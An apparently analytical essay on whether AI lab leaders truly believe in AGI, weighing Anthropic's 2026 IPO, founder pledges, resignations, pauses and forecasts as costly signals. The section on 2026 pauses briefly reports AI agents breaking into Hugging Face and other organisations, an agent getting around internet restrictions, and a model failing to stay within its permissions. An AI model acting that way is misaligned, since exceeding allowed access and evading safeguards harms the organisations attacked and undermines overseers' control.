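Anthropic sold its shares on 18 November at $83 each, above its suggested range of $70 to $78. The sale of 980 million shares, including a few of the founders' own, raised $81.3 billion. Investors ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, although the Nasdaq 100 index had fallen 4.4% in a week. True demand was probably lower, because large investors often ask for more than they want when they expect bankers to ration shares, and the bankers had told buyers that existing backers would come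 first.

Trading opened the next day at $111.50, 34% above the offering price. At that price, the shares sold in the offering were worth about $28 billion more than buyers had paid for them. If Anthropic was trying to raise as much money as possible from its story, it set the price too low, though banks commonly price shares low enough to produce a first-day rise.

Anthropic's valuation depends on which shares are counted. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a repost from the financial blog ZeroHedge, gives about 13.2 billion existing shares, worth $1.1 trillion at the IPO price. The more widely reported $1.5 trillion also includes employees' options and unvested shares, and 2 billion shares that Anthropic has set aside for future grants. The reporter Andrew Moran notes that the larger figure rose to about $2 trillion at the opening price.

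Buyers of Anthropic's shares paid about 22 times annual revenue at the IPO price of $83 and about 30 times at the opening price, based on the third-quarter rate of sales. They were not paying for current profits, since Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). The company's reported loss of $80 billion for the first half of the year was mostly an accounting charge. *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026), a finance professor's analysis of the prospectus, attributes $72 billion of that loss to a rise in the value of a convertible bond's conversion option, which took no cash out of the company.

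In June, Rolfes estimated how much revenue Anthropic would need to justify the $965 billion valuation that private investors had just agreed to. If shareholders want a 12% annual return and Anthropic grows 3% a year after 2030, it needs $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and has to turn about a third of that into cash. The November buyers paid 41% more per share than those private investors, so justifying their price would take roughly $490 billion to $630 billion, or seven to nine times the current revenue rate, within four years. Amazon and Walmart, the world's largest companies by sales, each take in about $700 billion a year at much thinner margins.

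These extraordinary numbers are possible without AGI. If AI made the $40 trillion of knowledge work in Anthropic's prospectus 5% more productive, and AI companies kept a quarter of the gain, they would earn $500 billion. Anthropic won't have the market to itself. With a third of it, the company would need a productivity gain of 15% to 20%. A tool that raised productivity that much in offices worldwide would be one of the most important inventions in history, but people would still do most of the work.

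The price also doesn't show that buyers think AGI is unlikely. Suppose AGI would give Anthropic $4 trillion of revenue in 2030. Using Rolfes's proportions, that would make the company worth about $10 trillion, so a 10% chance of it is worth about $1 trillion today. Two buyers could then pay the same $83 a share for different reasons. One might think AGI is a fantasy but value Claude as an office tool at about $1.5 trillion. The other might value the office tool at $500 billion and the 10% chance of AGI at $1 trillion.

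Damodaran suspects that many buyers did neither calculation. Before the listing, he argued that investors would price Anthropic rather than value it, meaning they would look at figures like annualised revenue and at what others were paying. He also pointed out that growth had slowed in the third quarter, as OpenAI won customers, computing power ran short and some businesses moved to cheaper open models.

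*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), by an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, suggests that people might buy AI shares as insurance against AGI. Someone whose salary AI might destroy could buy them because they should do well if she loses her job to AI. She would pay more than the expected profits justify because she dreads AGI. The paper doesn't test this theory, and Chen says an automated loop of AI agents wrote nearly all of it. But the logic is sound, and it means that even an investor who plainly expects AGI may not be optimistic about it.

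### Could only AGI justify the spending?

David Cahn of Sequoia Capital wrote in October 2025 that "nothing short of AGI" could justify companies' planned spending over the next ten years. If he is right, everyone who finances that spending is betting on AGI, whether or not they realise it.

His claim is about the whole industry, which makes it more plausible than the same claim about Anthropic. Milmo's January 2026 *Guardian* article, *‘We could hit a wall’*, cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that companies will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres by 2028, or nearly $1 trillion a year. Cahn's earlier estimates assumed that the companies using the hardware need revenue of about twice its cost, which suggests they would need $2 trillion a year. That is about 5% of the value of the world's knowledge work. If AI companies kept a quarter of the value they added, AI would have to make knowledge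 workers about 20% more productive within a few years.

This is a lot to expect from a chatbot, but far less than AGI. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst quoted by Milmo, compares the spending with the $600 billion a year that goes into oil and gas extraction and says one can think generative AI is important without believing in AGI. He expects it to change advertising, search and software. Cahn would have a stronger argument if he had said that only something much better than the AI of 2025 could justify the spending. AI did get much better over the following year, and Anthropic's sales grew with it.

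Many of those funding the data centres have structured their investments so that they don't depend on AGI. Morgan Stanley expected about half of the money to come from the cash flow of companies such as Google and Microsoft, which can absorb a bad investment, and the rest from sources such as private lenders. A lender who finances a data centre wants the tenant to pay the rent, and earns nothing extra if the tenant builds AGI. Lenders could still lose heavily if AI stalls, but that would show that they misjudged their tenants, not that they had expected AGI.

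Cahn's firm was among the first backers of Safe Superintelligence, so he is not a sceptic, and he has a stake in people thinking that AGI is necessary and possible.

### What the money says about the founders

Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion on the promise of superintelligence and the reputation of its founder, Ilya Sutskever. Anthropic raised about forty times as much in one week of November 2026, with the same kind of promise and $33.2 billion of sales. Sutskever may not have wanted more, but the comparison suggests that a company can raise billions on a story about AGI alone but needs customers to raise a hundred billion. This supports the capital account for OpenAI in 2019 and Safe Superintelligence now, since investors had almost nothing else to go on. It is evidence against that account for the much larger sums raised in 2026.

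An investor who sees a 5% chance of AGI may buy the same shares as one who sees a 90% chance. We learn more about investors' beliefs when they give something up, as Son did with Nvidia, or ask for protection. The convertible loans, staged payments and rights to withdraw suggest that most large investors wanted protection in case the labs turned out to be ordinary companies, or bad ones.

Investors' decisions are much weaker evidence of what the founders believe. An investor can't see whether Dario Amodei believes that AGI is near, but she can see his customers, costs and record, and these give her good reason to invest whether he is sincere, deluded or pretending. Nvidia would sell him chips in any of these cases. The backers of Safe Superintelligence did rely on a founder's judgement, but Sutskever had helped to start the deep learning boom and led research at OpenAI, so his talent would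 be worth paying for even if he were wrong about superintelligence.

Investors may also have learned about AGI from the founders. If Amodei persuades a fund manager that AGI is coming and she invests $1 billion, her investment shows that he is persuasive. It is further evidence that he believes it only if she could check his sincerity in some way that we can't. People who worked beside him for years can judge this better, but most of them were paid in shares and so had a financial stake in the company.

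## What have labs and their staff given up for what they say they believe?

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, gave up a stake in the company when he resigned on 8 September 2026. He had worked there for four months and would have owned his first shares two months later. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Giving up the stake makes his word count for more, but how much more depends on what a less sincere person would have done in his place.

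### When a sacrifice tells us something

Economists call an act like Coxon's a costly signal. Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might value a degree even if students learn nothing useful. Studying is easier for able people, so they are the only ones who find a degree worth the trouble. Likewise, a sacrifice separates believers from pretenders only if believers would find it worth making and pretenders would not.

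Suppose cancelling a risky model would bring a lab recruits and goodwill worth $30 million. Cancelling would be worth only that much to a leader who pretends to believe in the danger, but $230 million to one who does believe in it and values the reduction in danger at $200 million.

| Sales lost by cancelling | Pretender | Believer | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Cancels | Cancels | Nothing |
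| $100 million | Sells | Cancels | Who believes in the danger |
| $1 billion | Sells | Sells | Nothing |

People who refuse to make a very large sacrifice may still believe what they say. The believer's extra $200 million also depends on what her rivals do. If another lab would release an equally risky model a month later, cancelling makes nobody safer, and she has only the same $30 million as the pretender. The two will then behave alike, which makes much of what the labs did in 2026 hard to interpret.

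Making a promise requires no sacrifice, so keeping one is better evidence of belief. The person whose belief is in question also has to make the sacrifice, since an executive who spends shareholders' money reveals less about her beliefs than one who spends her own.

Someone who expects AGI and doesn't fear it would build as fast as possible, and so would someone who only wants sales. Giving up something significant to slow down makes sense mainly for someone who thinks AI is dangerous, and people who think so usually expect it to become very powerful.

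### The researcher who left two months early

Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). A week before resigning, he switched to safety research, but he could not shake a "feeling of impending doom". He said the money barely affected his decision.

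Nobody has published the value of the shares he gave up. It was probably high, because buyers in November paid 41% more per share than private investors had paid in May, around the time he joined.

The best self-interested explanation is that he wanted fame. His resignation post drew more than 125 million views, and he could build a career on that. He also kept his OpenAI shares. But he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", which could only hurt the value of those shares. Someone who wanted attention could have waited until November and received the Anthropic shares too. A cynic might reply that people listened because he gave them up. That is possible, but it would mean he gave up a lot of money to become famous for something he didn't believe.

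Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence of what he believes, and it makes him a useful witness to what his colleagues believe. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which someone embellishing the story would probably have left out.

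Some people who agreed with Coxon stayed, including Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of this could be "PR and marketing" before the companies' stock market listings. Her suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well, but the others' conduct doesn't rule it out. Safety researchers who are terrified of AI might stay because they think their work reduces the danger, but people might also stay without that fear because the job pays extremely well.

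### The founders' pledge and their share sale

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Amodei first made the promise in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who get rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic consequences, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. At the offering price, the promised shares were worth $112 billion, and each founder would keep about $4 billion.

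If Anthropic's founders fulfilled their pledges, it would be one of the largest gifts in history, and hard to explain as public relations. But Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to Sloan's *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*, and the founders have set no dates and named no recipients. At the time of the listing, the only founder's gift in the news had not yet been made. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to a government savings programme for children, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

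So far the pledge has cost the founders nothing, and it already gives them a good answer to politicians who want to tax AI fortunes. KSL quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, have gone further. Their spokesperson says they moved their whole stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it.

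Even a completed gift would be weak evidence of belief in AGI, because rich people who expect nothing unusual from AI also give away fortunes. The timing might be better evidence, since someone as worried about extinction as Amodei says he is has a strong reason to give quickly, while the money can still help people.

Anthropic's founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering at $83, or 23.65 million between them, for about $1.96 billion before costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026). At $74, the middle of the price range Anthropic had suggested, each founder's shares would have come to $250 million, so the founders had apparently agreed on a round sum each. Dario and Daniela Amodei had also sold shares privately in June 2025 and April 2026.

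The sale is weak evidence against the founders' belief in AGI. Someone certain that Anthropic would build AGI might keep every share, but almost anyone whose wealth was tied up in one company would want some cash. Dario Amodei still controlled about 239 million shares afterwards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*, so he had sold roughly 1.4% of his holding. Keeping the rest is also weak evidence that he believes in AGI, because the founders had agreed not to sell for up to a year.

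### Pauses, and one shelved model

Both companies stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026.

| When | What the company stopped | Estimated cost | Best self-interested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic held back a powerful model, Claude Mythos | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Avoiding blame for misuse |
| August | OpenAI paused some training, and kept its largest planned run on hold | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Its agents had attacked another company |
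| August | Anthropic paused riskier training and outside hacking tests | Several weeks of that work | Its models had broken into real organisations |
| September | OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | Unknown, with no end date | An agent had got around its internet restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Sales of one model | The model was unreliable |

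OpenAI describes its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on the 20th, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These three pauses don't show whether the labs believe what they say about AGI, because a lab that didn't believe it would also have had reason to pause. Airlines ground planes after a crash, whatever their executives think about the future of aviation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and carrying on as before would have risked lawsuits, regulation and another accident.

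GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence, because OpenAI stopped it before its public release. In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its permissions, as Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But customers don't want a model like that either, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. No accident had forced the company to hold the model back. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's revenue still grew by 145% in the second quarter, when Mythos was mostly off the market, so the company could easily afford the delay.

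In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz compares Amodei's list of sacrifices Anthropic has made with a list by Nathan Calvin, one of the company's critics. Amodei's list includes supporting SB 53 (a California AI safety law), blocking many biology questions, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's includes huge purchases of computing power, using Claude to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

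Anthropic's theory of how it does good makes its sacrifices harder to interpret. Amodei says many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down became interested in the practice after hearing this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him calling the strategy a success. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it expected the market to reward safe AI. If responsible behaviour is profitable, it may well spread through the industry, but a company that didn't believe what it said would behave responsibly too.

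Spending is a better guide to what labs believe than publicity, but there is little information about it. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not disclose its safety budget in the draft filing. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power it used for research in a sample week in July went to safety. That looks low for a company whose head of alignment science puts the chance of human extinction above 10%, although some safety work needs people more than computing power.

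### OpenAI's decision to stay private

On 12 September Altman told Ma that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). On 29 September he went further, saying that OpenAI would not go public until it could make "confident safety claims" about its models. He worried that listing in the middle of such a change would push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*).

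That same week, OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Raising money privately isn't hypocritical, because a company can choose its private investors and doesn't have to watch its share price every day, but it makes the sacrifice much smaller. Anthropic's listing and the private sale alongside it brought in about $119.5 billion, so OpenAI may have put off raising about $90 billion, which it can still raise later.

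OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to wait. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that OpenAI had already signalled it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027, and calls Altman's remarks a "cheeky dig" at Anthropic. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received its rival. A prospectus written that autumn would also have had to describe the Hugging Face attack to investors who could sue over any mistake.

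Altman hasn't said what would count as a confident safety claim, so OpenAI can decide for itself when it has made one. He added that it would be "kind of bad for the world" if the company waited too long. His concern about shareholder pressure may well be sincere, but OpenAI would probably have stayed private in 2026 even without that concern.

### The promise Anthropic took back

In September 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion, it published a policy that committed it to pausing development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. In February 2026, the month investors valued it at $380 billion, it replaced that commitment with published goals that it would grade itself on. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), a critical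 article in Tech Trenches, lists the valuations alongside the policy changes but doesn't claim that one caused the other.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause once keeping it might have cost billions. This is good evidence that the promise had required little sacrifice until then. When the company made it, a pause was a distant possibility and the promise helped set the company apart.

Anthropic's retreat from its 2023 promise to pause is weak evidence that its founders don't fear AI. A believer who thought her rivals would carry on without her would make the same argument as Kaplan, because pausing would set her company far back and make nobody safer. But Anthropic would have known about its rivals in 2023 too, so either it underestimated them or it promised more than it meant.

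The labs gave up just as little by calling for a joint slowdown, but a company that meant it would also work to get its rivals to agree. Amodei did some of that work in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. He proposed regulation, asked for a legal waiver so that rival labs could cooperate, and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did.

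Ten days later, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic said its call for a slower pace concerned models that could fully automate AI research, not those already available. This distinction is consistent, but it leaves Anthropic free to sell everything it currently makes.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would suit it. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Drawing on years of covering companies, Albergotti judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Some evidence supports Sacks's suspicion, though. A bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would have overridden significant parts of state AI law,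 according to Calvin, and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

But self-interest doesn't easily explain the timing of the September essay. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares, and AI stocks fell sharply after Amodei published it. Hindustan Times reported speculation that the banks might lower the valuation or postpone the offering. Someone interested only in the share price would have waited until December. Amodei did have a reason to hurry, since Coxon had resigned four days earlier and the company needed to respond, but a much blander statement would have been enough.

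### Amodei's November pledge and the six-week delay

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. The promise didn't depend on what rivals did. He said in a message reported by Hindustan Times that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure.

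Anthropic had been more guarded with the people buying those shares. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company would pace itself only if the whole industry did. In the September draft, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It also warned investors that its safety measures could slow it down compared with less careful competitors. That risk was serious because models less than six months old had brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter. The prospectus is compatible with Amodei's pledge only because Anthropic judges for itself how long is necessary, and it will never have to slow down if it finds every model safe on schedule.

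On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. He said no incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees.

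*Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that something was probably moved but objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The objection is fair, though Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring lawsuits. Amodei has promised to admit outside evaluators, who could check the next delay.

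Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, or about 19% every six weeks. If the delay pushed all of the company's growth back by six weeks, revenue in a similar quarter would be about 16%, or $2.7 billion, lower. The real loss is almost certainly smaller than this rough ceiling, because finished models will keep selling and Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects.

Anthropic could afford a much longer delay. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing, and owed about $70.7 billion under its contracts over the following year. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding more than $190 billion to the company's value. Some of the rise came from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day, but investors evidently didn't mind the delay much.

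Self-interest can also explain the delay. Anthropic used the time partly to protect its models, its most valuable property, from theft. In the same essay Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, while Anthropic itself would wait 14. Still, the delay is better evidence of concern about AI's dangers than the August pauses, because no accident forced it.

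Amodei also wrote that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can hold Anthropic to this promise only if they know what he believes, whereas they could have held it to the promise it dropped in February by comparing its models with its safeguards.

### Money staked on AGI

Someone who believed in AGI without fearing it would race rather than pause, so we can't use pauses to test for that belief. They would also buy computing power years before there was any use for it. Anthropic's contracts run until 2045, and technology start-ups don't usually back their claims with money "in quite such an extreme way", according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). If progress in AI stalled in 2027, Anthropic would still owe much of the $900.9 billion in those contracts, though it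 could cancel some of them.

Anthropic's long-term contracts to rent chips show that its leaders are confident about demand for AI, but AGI is only one possible reason for that confidence. Someone who thought AGI was only a sales pitch would have good reason to rent chips a year or two at a time. However, someone who expected very fast sales growth without AGI might also sign long contracts. About $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year, and Dagens PS cites a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028.

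If the bet failed, most of the losses would also fall on other people, mainly shareholders and the companies that build the data centres. The founders would lose most of their paper fortunes, so they have a real stake in it, but each would still have about $280 million from the offering.

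## How could a researcher tell the two explanations apart?

Long contracts for computing power fit more than one explanation of why companies pursue AGI. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs observations on which their predictions differ, such as the five below.

| Observation | Conviction account | Capital account | Reinforcement account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to different audiences | Everyone hears the same date for AGI, worded more cautiously where the law demands it | Investors and recruits hear the earliest dates, scientists and regulators later ones | Everyone hears the same date, and it gets closer as the company raises more |
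| Timing around funding rounds | Forecasts change when the models do | Forecasts shorten before a round and drift back afterwards | Forecasts shorten after a round, including a rival's, and stay short |
| Behaviour once money is plentiful | Leaders go on pursuing AGI | Talk of AGI fades | Leaders become more ambitious |
| Accuracy of forecasts | Errors have nothing to do with funding | Forecasts are too early, especially before a round | Forecasts are too early, and leaders are slow to correct them |
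| Private choices | Leaders invest and plan their lives as if AGI were coming | Leaders hedge against their own forecasts | Choices match claims, most closely among people with the most shares |

The capital column assumes that leaders say whatever brings in money. If investors instead picked founders who already believed in AGI, those founders would behave as predicted in the conviction column, and studying them could not show which explanation is right.

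The accuracy of a lab's forecasts is also an awkward test, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to found or join a lab. Even a lab full of honest people would therefore tend to predict AGI too early. A better test is whether the forecasts get earlier when the company needs money.

### How far one act should move us

A researcher can use Bayes' rule to weigh a leader's act as evidence of belief in AGI. The researcher divides the chance that a believer would do it by the chance that a pretender would, then multiplies the prior odds that the leader believes by the result. If 60% of believers and 30% of pretenders would delay a risky model, a delay doubles the odds. A researcher who started with even odds should then put them at 2 to 1, a 67% chance that the leader believes. Three independent acts of that strength would raise even odds to 8 to 1, or 89%.

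| Starting belief that the leader is sincere | After one such act | After three independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% |
| 80% | 89% | 97% |

A company's pitches to investors about AGI don't change these numbers, however many it makes, because believers and pretenders would both make such pitches.

Nobody has measured how likely a believer or a pretender is to do any of the things AI companies have done, so anyone who applies the rule has to guess those probabilities. The rule still shows where two people disagree. A critic who starts with a 20% chance of sincerity and an admirer who starts with 80% can agree on how strongly three acts count as evidence and still end up 30 points apart.

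The multiplication also requires the acts to be independent once we know whether a leader is a believer, meaning that one act doesn't change the probability of the next. The signals of 2026 don't meet this condition. Amodei's essay on pacing AI, Altman's statement that OpenAI would stay private that year and Coxon's resignation all came within five days, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. A company that only wanted to look responsible had good reason to make every available gesture that month.

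If both believers and pretenders who made one of the three gestures would certainly make the other two, then all three together provide no more evidence than one, and the odds stay at 2 to 1. If each later gesture is still slightly informative, say 1.2 times as likely from a believer, the odds reach 2.9 to 1. That is a 74% chance of sincere belief, compared with 89% if the gestures were independent.

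Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that labs and forecasters share social networks and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake. Language models drafted this report for the research organisation RAND, and the team revised it. The researchers also consider capital investment one of the more reliable signs of where AGI timelines are heading, partly because investors have their own money at risk. But investors may have got their view from lab leaders, so the forecasts and the investment shouldn't count as separate evidence.

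### Comparing what one company tells different audiences

A researcher could collect everything a company's leaders said about the future of AI over a few months, including pitch decks, the prospectus, messages to staff, testimony to lawmakers and scientific papers. An assistant would remove the names and any sign of the audience, and two coders would record what each passage predicts, by when, with what probability and under which definition of AGI. The main comparison would be between the same person's statements to different audiences in the same month, which holds the speaker's knowledge and temperament fixed. Repeating this at a company that wasn't raising money would show how much leaders vary their wording when they aren't seeking investment.

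Finance researchers already do something similar. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* compares the same stock analyst's earnings forecasts for companies whose chief executives belong to different political parties. Analysts were more pessimistic, and less accurate, about companies run by chief executives whose politics they didn't share. The researchers also used a language model to analyse the companies' calls with analysts, a method that makes it practical to code thousands of passages.

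The coders would need original transcripts. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the Forum's transcript of his session with Demis Hassabis, he says "I don't know" and then that "we might be" six to twelve months from models doing "most, maybe all" of that work. Fortune may have been reporting a different appearance. But a researcher who coded only news stories might wrongly conclude that Amodei was bolder in public than in his prospectus, because journalists had removed his hedges.

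Numbers need the same care. Amodei said in that session that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $1 billion to $10 billion in 2025, but the company's prospectus later put its 2025 revenue at $4.58 billion. He was probably quoting the annual rate at the end of the year, as start-ups usually do. Both figures can be right, but he gave the larger one to an audience that, unlike investors relying on the prospectus, couldn't sue over it.

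The main flaw in this design is that different legal rules apply to each audience, so a leader with one fixed belief will still speak differently to each. Researchers also see statements to staff mainly through leaks and lawsuits, which tend to reveal the embarrassing ones. A leader who expects his messages to leak will say the same thing to everyone, whether or not he believes it.

### Tracking forecasts before and after funding rounds

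Testing the table's second row requires a list of every dated forecast by a lab's leaders, alongside the dates on which the lab raised money. The comparison group is people who weren't raising money in the same weeks, such as the head of a lab inside a large company, or independent forecasters. Independent forecasters revise their estimates in both directions. Sarma and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025.

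Differences in definition can easily hide a real change in belief or look like one. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Those dates are 69 years apart, though a newspaper might well report the two questions as one. Rewording a question without changing the definition also moved answers by ten to fifteen years. If a chief executive talks about AGI one spring and "powerful AI" the next, his forecast may seem to jump even though he hasn't changed his mind.

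The more serious flaw is that labs tend to raise money just after releasing an impressive model. The release gives investors a reason to pay more and may lead founders to sincerely expect AGI sooner, so optimistic forecasts and funding rounds will coincide even if neither affects the other. A researcher could look for rounds whose timing was set by a contract or market conditions instead. There may be too few such rounds, given how often OpenAI and Anthropic have raised money.

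### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, asked Amodei and Hassabis in Davos on 20 January 2026 about predictions they had made a year earlier. Amodei had predicted that a model would match a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and he didn't think that would turn out to be far off. Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He kept to that estimate and said one or two ingredients might still be missing.

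Anthropic was in the middle of a funding round, as Minton Beddoes pointed out, while Google pays for DeepMind out of its own earnings. So the man raising money gave the earlier date, as the capital account predicts.

This contrast is weak evidence for the capital account. If leaders shorten their forecasts to attract money, the fundraiser was nearly certain to give the earlier date. If the two men honestly disagreed, the chance was about even. The contrast is therefore about twice as likely under the capital account, which would raise that account's probability from 50% to 67%. Even 67% is too high, because someone who honestly expects AGI soon is more likely to start a company and raise billions for it, so the conviction account also predicts that fundraisers will tend to have earlier dates.

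Other details of the session weaken the contrast further. Neither man had changed his forecast much in a year, so there is no sign that Amodei shortened his for the funding round. They were also predicting different things, since Hassabis said he counts robotics as part of AGI. Each reasoned from the work his company knows best. Amodei expects models that write code and do AI research to help build the next models faster, and said some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write code themselves. Hassabis thinks coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, while checking a new chemical compound may require a slow experiment.

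Minton Beddoes also asked whether an independent lab could survive until it had enough revenue. Amodei cited Anthropic's sales growth and said that more capable models bring in more revenue, without mentioning AGI. That is roughly the pitch one would expect from a company that had found customers.

Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good for the world, and Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished he had five to ten years. Someone who only wanted to excite investors would have little reason to say this, though saying it required no sacrifice. When asked why he didn't slow down, Amodei said rival countries were building the same technology and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce.

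A researcher could learn more by comparing Amodei's forecasts from a month when Anthropic needed money with his forecasts from a month when it didn't. Anthropic raised so much in November 2026 that it may not need to raise again for years. If his forecasts move to later dates during that time while models keep improving as expected, the investor capital explanation will be more plausible than it is now.

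### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a standard way to score predictions. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If an event didn't happen, someone who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.04. Averaging the scores over many forecasts shows whose predictions have been more accurate.

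Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI would happen only once and hasn't happened, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed. A researcher would therefore have to test smaller claims with dates. Amodei's six-to-twelve-month forecast for software engineering runs out on 20 January 2027, and his forecast of a Nobel-level model runs out at the end of that year. He gave no probability for either, so the researcher would have to agree with outside judges on what his words meant before the results came in.

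The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) already provides a comparison group. It regularly asks computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy experts and forecasters with strong records the same questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. A researcher could compare Amodei's forecasts about AI that speeds up AI research with the panel's, which are covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

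The gap with the labs remained wide in 2026. In the panel's survey of April and May, the median expert who assumed that AGI would arrive this century expected it in 2050, under a demanding definition that covers every mainly non-physical occupation. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. We should see this shift towards the labs' views if the labs were closer to the truth, but also if years of confident talk had influenced the outsiders.

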